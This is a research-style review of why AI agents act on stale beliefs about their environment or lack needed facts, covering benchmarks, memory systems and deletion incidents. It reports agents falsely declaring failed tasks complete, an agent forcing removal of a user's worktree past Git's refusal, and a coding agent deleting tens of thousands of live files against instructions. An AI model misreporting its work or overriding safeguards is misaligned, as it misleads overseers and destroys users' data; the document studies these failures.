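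In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi gave a model reasoning that contained a false belief. They built 122 pairs of histories that were identical except for the lock on one file, which the background program had toggled once. With the reasoning it had written for the history in which the file was locked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 pairs. With the reasoning it had written for the history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs, even though the correct history was still in the prompt.

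The experiment covers one small environment and models from one developer. Reasoning also reduced violations in Qwen3 models of other sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but all are far smaller than frontier models.

### Files that change after the agent reads them

The agent in the lock experiment was told about every change, but many real settings provide no such notice. To test more capable models without notice, Liu and colleagues built 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and falsified a key sentence in each task. After the agent read the false sentence, the test software restored the original, so the file was correct but the agent's context still contained the false version.

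The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40. When the files never changed, all three models answered every question correctly.

| What the harness did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Told the agent that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent view the exact change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
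| Repaired or removed the old text in the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A bare notice helped mainly when it led the agent to check the files again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after the notice, but in only 6 of the other 22.

The last row shows Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues propose. It records which file each observation came from. After a small edit to the file, it updates the old text in the agent's context. After a larger edit, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again. With Claude Sonnet 5, Concord also used less than half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as making the agent view each change.

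The system got its perfect scores in a setting that suited it. The prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss a change that a person made to the file in another program. It also does not update summaries, plans or decisions based on the old text. If the shop agent had written in its plan that customers pay for shipping on an order of 60, correcting the threshold in its context would not correct the plan.

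### Tools that change between tasks

Local rules about tools can expire too, even though an agent has good reason to carry them from one task to the next.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as `fn_3d8a`, and the agents had to discover by trial what each one did. Each episode had five tasks. Before every new task, the benchmark reassigned seven of the names to different tools, and the agent had to notice this from the results of its calls.

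The strongest models handled changing tool names well. With fixed names, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five tasks in all 20 episodes. With changing names, Claude still completed them in every episode and Gemini in 90%. The smaller Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 55% to 25%. In one of its runs, the name it had used to search for files began to return empty results. It kept calling that name with new search patterns, apparently looking for an explanation in the files, although it was the tool that had changed.

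Even when Claude Sonnet 5 recovered, it needed an average of 194 actions per completed episode, compared with 116 when the names stayed fixed. An agent with a record of the old names can do better, because the tools exchange names in a cycle. Suppose that `p` used to read files, `q` tested connections and `r` searched. The agent calls `p` to read a file, but `p` now searches. Its record lists `r` for searching, so it tries `r`, which now tests connections. The record lists `q` for that, so it tries `q` and finds the reading tool. In the benchmark, this method takes at most six extra calls if the agent's record was complete and current before the change, while a random search takes 14 on average.

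The agents rarely used the shortcut. After finding a changed name, Claude Sonnet 5 tried the next name in the chain within three calls in 14.1% of cases, compared with 10.6% expected from random choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than chance. More reasoning raised Gemini's completion rate from 10% to 90%, but Toh and colleagues found no sign that the models were using the shortcut more. Real software updates rarely move names around a ring, so failing to use this shortcut is weak evidence about how well agents handle ordinary changes.

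Some changes produce no odd result at all. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a calendar service that renames the field `attendees` to `guests`. If an agent sends the old field, the service accepts the request, ignores the field and stores an event without participants. To test such silent changes, they had six models complete a task and then a similar one, either on the same version of a service or on another version. Other runs had no earlier task. The success rates on the final task were:

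| | No experience | Experience with the current version | Experience with the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

The incomplete documentation might give a priority as a number from 1 to 4 without saying whether 1 or 4 is the highest. An agent's experience was then very valuable until the environment changed, after which it was worse than having no experience.

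Experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation. They searched it before their first attempt in at most 6% of runs, and no more often when their experience was outdated. Their success rate was only 49% even when the tool definition in the prompt listed the new field. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." With complete documentation, agents ended 347 of the 348 failed runs by reporting that the task was done.

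Agents' success rate with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Outdated experience did less harm in a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script than in the conversation, but it still lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid experience.

Xu and colleagues tested several remedies on agents that succeeded 46% of the time with complete documentation and 23% with incomplete documentation. With complete documentation, telling the agents that the service had changed raised their success rate only to 50%. An instruction to consult the documentation raised it to 99% when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. With incomplete documentation, even the instruction next to the request achieved only 25%, because the documentation did not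 contain the answer.

Making the agent read back the stored result raised success to 91% and 69% in the two settings, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The services were small and artificial, with one silent change each, but in general a read-back check can expose an outdated rule even if nobody has documented the change.

### Memories that nothing openly contradicts

New information can undermine an earlier belief without referring to it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions that they have a broken leg. The assistant should then stop suggesting cycling to work, even though the user never withdrew the first statement.

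Their benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another takes the old fact for granted, and the last is an ordinary request whose answer should reflect the change. The best of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall:

| | Asked directly | Ordinary request | Request that assumes the old fact |
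|---|---|---|---|
| New fact about the same thing, such as a new home | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| New fact with an indirect effect, such as an injury that rules out cycling | 69% | 55% | 14% |

The last column is the hardest to interpret, because a model that draws up a bicycle maintenance plan may be following the user's request rather than forgetting the broken leg. The drop from 92% to 71% is better evidence that a model can identify a change when asked and still fail to use it.

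Some of the scenarios also depend on world knowledge. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved. A model without knowledge of where bark scorpions live will keep the outdated belief that the user lives in Portland.

Separate memory systems often stored the new fact without invalidating the old one. LightMem, the best of the existing systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but more than half of the answers based on those retrievals were wrong. Chao and colleagues built a system that identifies which older memories each new fact makes obsolete. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o mini, overall accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, but accuracy on ordinary requests was only 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones.

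An outdated memory can override what the agent currently observes. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o cross a grid of ice while avoiding holes. The prompt always contained the current grid in text form. Without memory, the agent fell into a hole in 28.0% of runs. When it also had an old map that was wrong about some cells, it fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs. The rate dropped to 31.6% when the model first compared the map with the current grid and deleted the conflicting entries.

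That comparison depends on the model reading its surroundings correctly. GLM-5.1 was good at spotting outdated entries when the current grid was given as text, but missed nearly all of them when the same grid was given as an image.

### Deciding what to check

Checking everything before every action would prevent many of these errors, but each check uses time that the agent could have spent on the task. Song and Cai propose a way of choosing. Before each action, their system, EnvProbe, gives every belief i a score:

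ρᵢ = cᵢ + dᵢ + sᵢ + uᵢ

Here cᵢ is the belief's importance to the task, dᵢ its relevance to the next action, sᵢ the estimated time since the last check, and uᵢ the agent's own uncertainty. The agent checks the highest-scoring belief if its score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget.

In tasks with tools that depended on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In tasks about the locations of objects and routes, the gain was smaller, from 30.3% to 34.1%. In one of the paper's comparisons, agents that never checked anything reached 38.7% on these spatial tasks. The comparisons may not cover the same runs, but this result makes it unclear whether checking helped there at all. The only model tested was GPT-4o mini.

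An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to which of its beliefs are stale. If an agent has ten false beliefs and is confident in seven of them, a method that checks only uncertain beliefs can find at most three. Such a method is especially likely to miss a stale belief, since the agent may have confirmed it earlier and have no reason to doubt it. Leaving uncertainty out of the score raised the share of correct beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. An agent can have more accurate beliefs but too few steps left to complete the task.

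### When cleaning the history makes things worse

Old mistakes in the context can mislead an agent, so a harness might remove them or rewrite them as successes. However, editing the context does not undo the mistakes' effects on the environment.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with tasks in which an agent fills the empty slots of a plan by looking up the right value for each. They had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 points where an agent had just entered a wrong value. For each point, they varied the history but kept the environment the same, with the wrong value still in it. They measured how many of the next two or three unfinished slots ended up correct.

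| History | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten to show the agent entering the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, but in the rewritten one the slot looks finished, so the agent has little reason to return to it. The rewriting gave the agent a false belief about the environment and removed the visible error that could have alerted it.

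This explains only part of the drop. About two-thirds of it came from slots that the rewriting had not touched, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this. Truth was also not the only difference between the helpful note and the rewritten history, since the note came as a user message and said that work remained.

A further experiment varied the environment as well as the history. It used AppWorld, the set of simulated apps in which many agents had falsely recorded success. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped each run after the agent had written something to a database. They then either kept the change or removed it, and showed the next agent a message reporting either success or failure. These are the shares of tasks that the next agent completed:

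| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |

In both rows, the agents did better with the true message. This is why a cosmetic clean-up does harm while Concord's edits to the context, which update an old observation to match the current file, can help. A harness that removes an error from the history would likewise need to repair the environment, or leave the error visible and add a correction.

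False reports of failure also caused duplicate rows in the database. In the tasks where the original action had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

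## How missing background knowledge leads an agent astray

An agent can see its environment accurately and still do the wrong thing because it lacks a general fact, like the agent that overwrote a web page with `cp`.

Language models learn facts as a by-product of training to predict text. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next word in each passage more probable, and a fact that helps with many of these predictions usually ends up encoded in the weights. Nearly every model has learned what `cp` does because thousands of web pages explain it, but a fact that appears only in one manual's footnote may leave no usable trace. Larger models generally retain more of these rare facts.

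The training text also stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so that model's weights hold nothing that first became public in June. Coverage of the last months before a cutoff is often thin, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Other facts are missing because nobody published them or nobody knows them yet.

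### Four kinds of gap and how to close them

| Missing fact | Example | Main way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public, but the model did not learn it | How a deletion command treats a link to another folder | Search or documentation |
| Newer than the model's training | The new name of a field in a calendar service | Search or documentation |
| Private | Which folders on a computer the user still needs | Asking, or reading internal documents |
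| Unknown to everyone | The temperature at which a new compound decomposes | Experiment |

Facts newer than the model's training data are especially easy to miss, because the model often has an outdated answer instead of none. An agent that learned the calendar service's old field name has no obvious reason to check whether the name has changed.

A model also has to understand the context and acronyms of a request before it can search efficiently, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience*. If it misreads an acronym, it may look up the wrong thing and find accurate information that doesn't answer the request.

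An agent cannot find private facts with a search engine. For example, a company's staff may all know that a certain report must not go out before Thursday, even though nobody wrote this down. The agent then has to ask, which is a problem if it works overnight while its user is asleep.

Experiments can fill several of these gaps. An agent that doesn't know how a command treats links can try it on a scratch folder containing one link. When nobody knows the fact, experiment is the only option, but a single result can have several explanations. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, the agent turns each surprise into a testable claim of the form "if condition C holds, action A will produce result Y." When a batch of compound X decomposes, the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel, so the system can keep all three claims until a test distinguishes between them.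 It specifies in advance what would count for and against each claim. Because one ruined batch is not enough to establish a rule, a claim must hold again in a later episode, with a different batch, before the agent may rely on it.

Each experiment uses up some of the task's available actions, so the system runs one only if the result could change a decision. In Reactor Lab, a simulated laboratory where an agent must discover quantitative laws, the system completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones. The other systems that Wang and colleagues tested there completed none.

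### How a gap becomes an action

A model can answer a question with "I don't know", but it can't write a command that way. A script that deletes a folder either follows symbolic links or doesn't, even if its author never thought about them. When an agent lacks the knowledge to choose, it usually does whatever is normal in its training text. These defaults are often right, but the command looks the same when they are wrong.

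Inklings Codex's *Worktree Ownership Boundary*, a page from a software project's notes, describes an error by an agent that lacked a private fact, namely who owned a worktree. A team of agents had been using Git worktrees, which are separate working copies of one repository. When the work was done, the lead agent listed the worktrees and removed every one under a certain folder, including one that belonged to the user and held unfinished work from an earlier session. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree with uncommitted changes, but the agent forced the removal and the user lost the changes.

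The agent assumed that all the worktrees in Git's list belonged to its team. The list was accurate, but it does not show who created each worktree, so reading it again would not have helped. Asking the user would have corrected the assumption.

An agent that doesn't know a rule can also form a false belief about the damage a command will do. *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a user's report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, traces the loss of most of a drive to a single backslash. The command to delete a folder gave the path in quotation marks with a backslash at the end, as in `"D:\path\folder\"`. Windows programs can treat a quotation mark that follows a backslash as part of the text, so the path did not end where it should have, and the deletion spread to the top of the drive.

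The command deleted files silently and printed only its failures. The computer recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds, while the agent saw only a few errors about files that other programs were using. These errors listed locations outside the target folder, but the agent treated them as a harmless problem with the clean-up. The diagnosis of faulty quoting is the user's own, though a reply to a similar complaint, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, described the scenario as familiar and also blamed quoting. The faulty quoting may have come from Cursor's software rather than the model, in which case the agent's missing knowledge was about its own harness.

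### The Windows junction incident

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The Reddit post has since disappeared, and Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

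The files were behind junctions. A junction is a link to a separate folder, which can be on another volume of the same computer, as Microsoft's *Hard Links and Junctions* explains. It looks like an ordinary folder. If `mirror\data` is a junction to `project\data`, the paths `mirror\data\prices.csv` and `project\data\prices.csv` lead to the same file. Removing only the junction leaves that file in place, but deleting the junction's contents deletes the file from `project\data`.

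The project was software for analysing historical stock option data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer told the agent to copy the necessary files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy of the project used for testing. By Antipov's account, the agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

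The mirror contained 614 junctions that led to the live project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files, according to its log, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The rest included data from the project's Git repository. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. After the script finished, the agent reported that it had broken something.

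The agent had instructions to leave the live files alone, so it presumably did not expect its script to touch them. Two facts could have corrected that expectation. One is a rule about the script, which deleted whatever lay behind a junction. The other is a fact about this disk, namely that the mirror contained junctions. The kind of error depends on which of the two the agent had:

| Knew the script would follow junctions | Knew the mirror contained junctions | Kind of error |
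|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Knowledge gap |
| Yes | No | State error |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Neither: the agent failed to connect the two facts |

The general danger was public knowledge. Microsoft (2025) described how a Windows service that cleans up its temporary folder can follow a junction and delete system files. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists a similar case. If asked, a Claude model in use in September 2026 could very likely have explained what a junction is and why deleting through one is dangerous.

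It is less certain that the agent knew how its own script would behave. Microsoft's *Reparse Points*, on the mechanism behind junctions, warns of behaviour that "departs from behavior most Windows developers expect". Slight Future explains that on Linux, the standard command for deleting a folder removes a link but leaves its target alone. The agent might have expected the same on Windows, though there is no evidence that it did. It might also have checked for links with a method that misses junctions, such as the usual Python test for symbolic links. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to a failure to recognise certain Windows links, which would fit this explanation.

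There is even less evidence about what the agent had seen of the disk. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the junctions as real folders. An agent might do this because it did not know they were junctions, or because it knew but did not think the difference mattered. Neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports whether the agent had listed the mirror in a way that would reveal the junctions. If the existing script had built the mirror, the agent may have come across them while working out why that script failed.

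It is therefore unclear which kind of error caused the incident. The two kinds are also connected, because an agent that has the danger in mind will check for junctions before deleting anything.

A trial run that only counted the files could have prevented the loss in any of the four cases. It would have counted 55,550 files, more than seven times as many as the mirror held. An agent with a rough idea of the mirror's size could have seen that something was wrong, even if it did not suspect junctions.

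### Noticing that a fact is missing

An agent that knows it is unsure of a rule can work out whether to look it up. Let q be the probability it gives to its default being right, L the cost of acting on a wrong default, and c the cost of looking up the answer. The agent should look it up when

(1 − q) · L > c

If losing the project is 10,000 times as bad as having to do a search, the agent should search unless it is more than 99.99% sure that its assumption is right. An agent that doesn't notice it is making an assumption in effect treats the assumption as certain. It then acts as if skipping the search carries no risk, so no loss is large enough to justify a search.

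AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures both what models know and whether they recognise what they don't. Jackson and colleagues describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks which type of error JavaScript raises when a program tries to delete `super.prop`. The models have no search or other tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. Each answer is correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or an abstention (a), which gives three measures:

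- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions that it does not answer correctly.
- Net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves abstentions at zero.

Under the net score, a guess with probability q of being right adds q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when q is above 50%. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing never lowers the score. Jackson and colleagues, following earlier research, partly blame such tests for models' habit of guessing.

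In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61%). Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 22%.

Recall and abstention also come apart in the 2026 results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, puts Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy at 68%, with a net score of 46. The difference of 22 points is its share of wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving c − i = 54 and i = 0.11 · (100 − c) gives its accuracy and its share of wrong answers:

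| | Correct | Wrong | Partially correct or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

When Fable 5.1 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Some of these answers may have come from another model, because Fable 5.1 can pass questions on. Its predecessor, Fable 5, passed on 9% of the questions in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the 2026 results, at 4%. It is not among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

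Fable 5.1 might do better than Carbon when the agent has to rely on memory and mistakes do little harm. If the agent can search, Carbon's tendency to abstain may be more useful than Fable 5.1's extra nine points of recall, since an abstention can prompt a search. Jackson and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated models may not use tools when they need them.

The benchmark mostly tests public facts that models failed to learn. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information that first became public in 2025, and none should require private information. The benchmark probably also overstates how well agents notice gaps in their knowledge, because each question asks directly about the missing fact and the instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. In the junction incident, nobody asked the agent what its script would do to a junction, so it would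 have had to think of that question itself.

### What happens when the agent gets the missing knowledge

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, complete documentation helped agents that were new to a service, but agents that had used the service before rarely opened the documentation before their first attempt. Most runs by the inexperienced agents succeeded even when the documentation was incomplete, perhaps because agents often guess a missing convention correctly.

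Wang and colleagues tested know-how that the agents had gathered themselves. Besides the household game ALFWorld, they used ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science tasks. Some agents could consult a record of what earlier actions had led to, and some could use rules that the system had distilled from experience and then tested. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| | Neither | Record of past actions | Tested rules | Both |
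|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 66% | 69% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 55% | 76% | 77% |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 48% | 64% | 69% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 53% | 59% | 71% | 72% |

Tested rules helped more than the raw record in every row, and adding the record to the rules helped little further. An agent with only the record still has to work out the general rules.

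The gains from the rules come only partly from the information in them, because the system also uses the rules to veto actions and to chain steps into a plan, which can produce actions the model had not proposed. An agent that received the same rules as plain text might gain less. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In ScienceWorld, a plain ReAct agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with neither the record nor the rules, completed 56% of the tasks. The full system beat it by 9 percentage points, about half of the 18-point gain in the table.

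## Tests that tell a false environment belief from a missing fact

The published accounts do not show whether the junction incident was a state error or a knowledge gap. An investigator who has the trajectory or can rerun the task can narrow this down by asking four questions.

| Question | Typical answer for a state error | Typical answer for a knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence would have corrected the agent, and could it get it? | An observation of the environment, often already seen or one check away | A rule, from a manual, a person or an experiment |
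| Does supplying the true state repair the run? | Yes | No |
| Does supplying the general fact repair the run? | No | Yes |
| Does the failure recur when the run is repeated? | Sometimes | Often every time |

Each of these questions can mislead, so it helps to ask more than one.

### Was the evidence available?

The evidence against a false belief may already be in the agent's context, may take one check to find, or may be unavailable. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory could have run `pwd` at any point to find its mistake. If an agent confirms that a folder exists and a clean-up program deletes it just before the agent's next command, the agent could not have known that the folder was gone.

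Zhao and colleagues sorted their failed runs largely by this question. They call an error "epistemic" if the information needed to avoid it was available but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it, and a "competence" error if the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or ability. Two people labelled every failed run and agreed closely, with Cohen's κ between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. However, both started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably increased their agreement.

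Asking what kind of evidence would have corrected the agent separates the two kinds of error better than asking whether the information was available. A directory listing can correct a belief about the current state, while a manual page can correct a belief about a rule. Availability is a weaker test because the manual for `cp` is often on the same machine as the files, so an agent that overwrites a file because it doesn't know how `cp` works could also have looked up the answer.

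Hindsight also makes checks look more obvious than they were. An investigator who knows that the change of directory failed would naturally run `pwd`, but the agent had no particular reason to doubt the `cd` command more than the others. The investigator should also reconstruct the context at the moment of the error, because the full trajectory may contain evidence that the model could no longer see if the harness had already replaced an early observation with a summary.

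An agent may fail to respond even to evidence already in its context. Zhao and colleagues found visible signs of error about equally often in failed runs (72%) and successful ones (74%). Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. In many failed runs, then, the agent needed to respond better to the observations it had more than it needed another one.

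### Does the true state repair the run?

An oracle intervention gives the agent a correct piece of information and measures how much its performance improves. If an accurate description of the environment turns failures into successes, a false belief about the environment is a likely cause of the failures.

In LUMINA, Rakhsha and colleagues ran such an experiment with three games. One was the list-shortening game ListWorld. In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching tree for a node with a certain value. Each action reveals the children of one node, so the agent must track which branches it has not explored. In GridWorld, the agent crosses a square grid from a known start to a known goal and receives a penalty for stepping into a hole.

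Since a program can compute the exact state and the best move in each game, the researchers could offer three kinds of help at every turn:

- State help describes the current state in words, such as the agent's location on the grid.
- Planning help gives the agent a small subtask that lies on an optimal route and requires no thinking ahead.
- History pruning deletes the record of earlier moves. It is available only together with state help, because the agent could not otherwise work out where it was.

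They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in all three games, and Gemma 3 and GPT-4o in ListWorld. State help made the most difference in TreeWorld, probably because the agent often has to backtrack there, and had little effect in GridWorld. In ListWorld, the Qwen3 models gained most from history pruning. Gemma 3 had similar results there, with large gains from state help and pruning but little from planning. In GridWorld, planning help improved performance and pruning made it worse. Pruning helped the smaller Qwen3 models but tended to hurt the larger ones, and it showed signs of hurting GPT-4o too.

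The results for TreeWorld and GridWorld differ partly because the models had less room to improve in GridWorld. Rakhsha and colleagues compared the games at difficulty levels where the models succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld, but about 75% of the time in GridWorld. Help could therefore raise the success rate by at most about 70 percentage points in the first two games and about 25 in GridWorld.

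An agent can also gain a lot from state help even if it is usually right about the state. In ListWorld, a single wrong removal ruins the run, so an agent that picks the right item 95% of the time at each of 20 removals finishes about 36% of its runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If all its mistakes come from losing track of the list, perfect state help would raise that to 100%. In the actual games, more than 60% of the models' moves could be optimal even where almost no run succeeded.

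These results cannot show whether state errors or knowledge gaps matter more, because Rakhsha and colleagues deliberately built games that need almost no outside knowledge and put all the rules in the prompt. The agents therefore had little to gain from being given more facts.

If an oracle tells the agent something it could not have worked out, an improvement shows only that the information was useful. Chattopadhayay and Halder avoided this in a test with the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. They gave GPT-4o the exact probabilities of the tiger being behind each door, based on what it had heard so far, rather than the tiger's actual location.

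Each sound points to the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening again costs 1. Opening a door after one sound therefore loses 6.5 points on average:

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After two sounds from the same side, the probability of being right rises to about 97%, and opening the door earns about 6.7 points on average. Without the exact probabilities, GPT-4o opened a door at once in every episode and succeeded in 32 of 40. With them, it usually listened again and succeeded in 38 of 40.

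It is doubtful that this measures a false belief, because the model may have known which door was more likely to be safe but failed to weigh the consequences of being wrong. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since the same set-up succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes in a separate run. On a harder problem, in which the agent had to find and attack vulnerable machines in a network, the exact probabilities did not clearly improve the score.

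If accurate state information fails to repair a run, the agent may still have had a false belief, because it may not use the information. Mouseli and Moayedi found that an accurate table of the locks in the file-lock experiment did not reproduce the benefit of the model's own reasoning. Agents also ignored accurate results in Xu and colleagues' experiment on outdated experience. When the service returned the stored record after every write, success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the returned record showed that the result was wrong, but the agent did not write again.

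The same experiment shows that state help can fix an error about a rule. The agents were using an outdated rule, such as an old field name, and the returned record showed them only what was now stored. But an agent that saw a calendar event without participants could infer that the field had changed. An investigator who checked only whether state help worked would have classified this as a state error.

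### Does the general fact repair the run?

The effect of supplying a fact depends on where it appears in the context. Xu and colleagues gave agents with outdated experience the current documentation, which contained the rule they needed. The agents succeeded in 99% of runs when the documentation was in the same message as the request, but in only 54% to 55% when it was in the system prompt or the tool description, and in about 45% without it. An investigator who tried only the system prompt might have concluded that the missing rule was a minor problem.

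Supplying a fact can also help an agent that already knows it. For example, a warning that deletion scripts may follow junctions would remind an agent that knew this but had not thought of it. To check whether the agent already knew the rule, the investigator can ask the same model about it in a new session, without the rest of the task. If the model answers correctly several times, the fact is in its weights, and the agent erred by not applying it.

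A general warning may even prevent a state error by prompting the agent to look again. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a folder contains no junctions might recheck it after reading that junctions are dangerous.

### Supplying the state and the fact, separately and together

The most informative experiment would run the same task under four conditions: with no help, with the true state of the environment, with the general fact, and with both.

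| What repairs the run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the state | State error |
| Only the fact | Knowledge gap |
| Either one | The two are connected, and each piece of information lets the agent work out or check the other |
| Only both together | The agent had a false belief and also lacked the fact |
| Neither | Poor planning or execution, or the agent ignored the help |

The household-game experiment by Kumar and colleagues, with its state tracker and rule check, has roughly this design. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned but did not run a version of their experiment without the general description of the problem. That version would have varied the agent's knowledge as well as its information about the state.

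*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment on real programming tasks. It gave coding agents up to five kinds of correct information about a problem in an existing software project. "Execution context" resembles the environment's state. It shows which parts of the code call one another on the way to the problem, usually with the surrounding lines. "API usage" resembles the missing fact. It lists the functions the solution should call, with their arguments and definitions.

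With GPT-5 on 220 Python tasks from SWE-bench-Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, execution context alone led to success in 31.7% of cases. Execution context and API usage together raised this to 44.1%. Across all the benchmarks, their relative value depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | No help | Execution context | API usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | 23.2% | 39.8% | 37.7% |
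| Adding a feature | 13.3% | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| Reorganising existing code | 28.4% | 40.9% | 50.0% |

API usage helped less on an older benchmark whose tasks mostly involve well-known libraries. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models already knowing those libraries. The smaller benefit is consistent with API usage working by filling knowledge gaps.

However, neither kind of information isolates one cause of error. Execution context describes code that the agent may not have read yet, so an improvement from adding it doesn't show that the agent had a false belief, let alone that it lost track of a changing state. The API list comes from the correct solution, so it also gives away part of the answer. Excluding functions built into the programming language, about 82% of the listed functions belonged to the project itself, so most of the "knowledge" was local rules that the agent could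 have found by reading the code.

The most useful information in the experiment was tests that show exactly what a correct solution must do, which raised success on bug fixes from 23.2% to 67.3%. These tests supply neither the environment's state nor a general fact. Many agents evidently struggled because the task description was vague. In an experiment that supplied only states and facts, such failures would fall in the "neither" row.

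### Does the failure recur?

Repeating a run can show whether the agent made an occasional slip or has a lasting problem. Suppose an agent loses track of a file in 30% of its attempts at a task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails three times in a row is then

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

An agent that lacks a fact it needs for a task can fail every attempt at that task. The average failure rate on a benchmark doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from occasional slips. Imagine two agents that attempt 1,000 tasks three times each and fail 30% of their attempts. One has a 30% chance of a slip on each attempt, so it fails about 27 tasks all three times. The other lacks a necessary fact for 300 tasks and always succeeds on the rest, so it fails all 300 three times.

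A misleading environment also causes repeated failure. In the wrong-directory run, the command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. It would do the same on a fresh copy of the environment, and each time it could mislead even an agent that knew every relevant rule.

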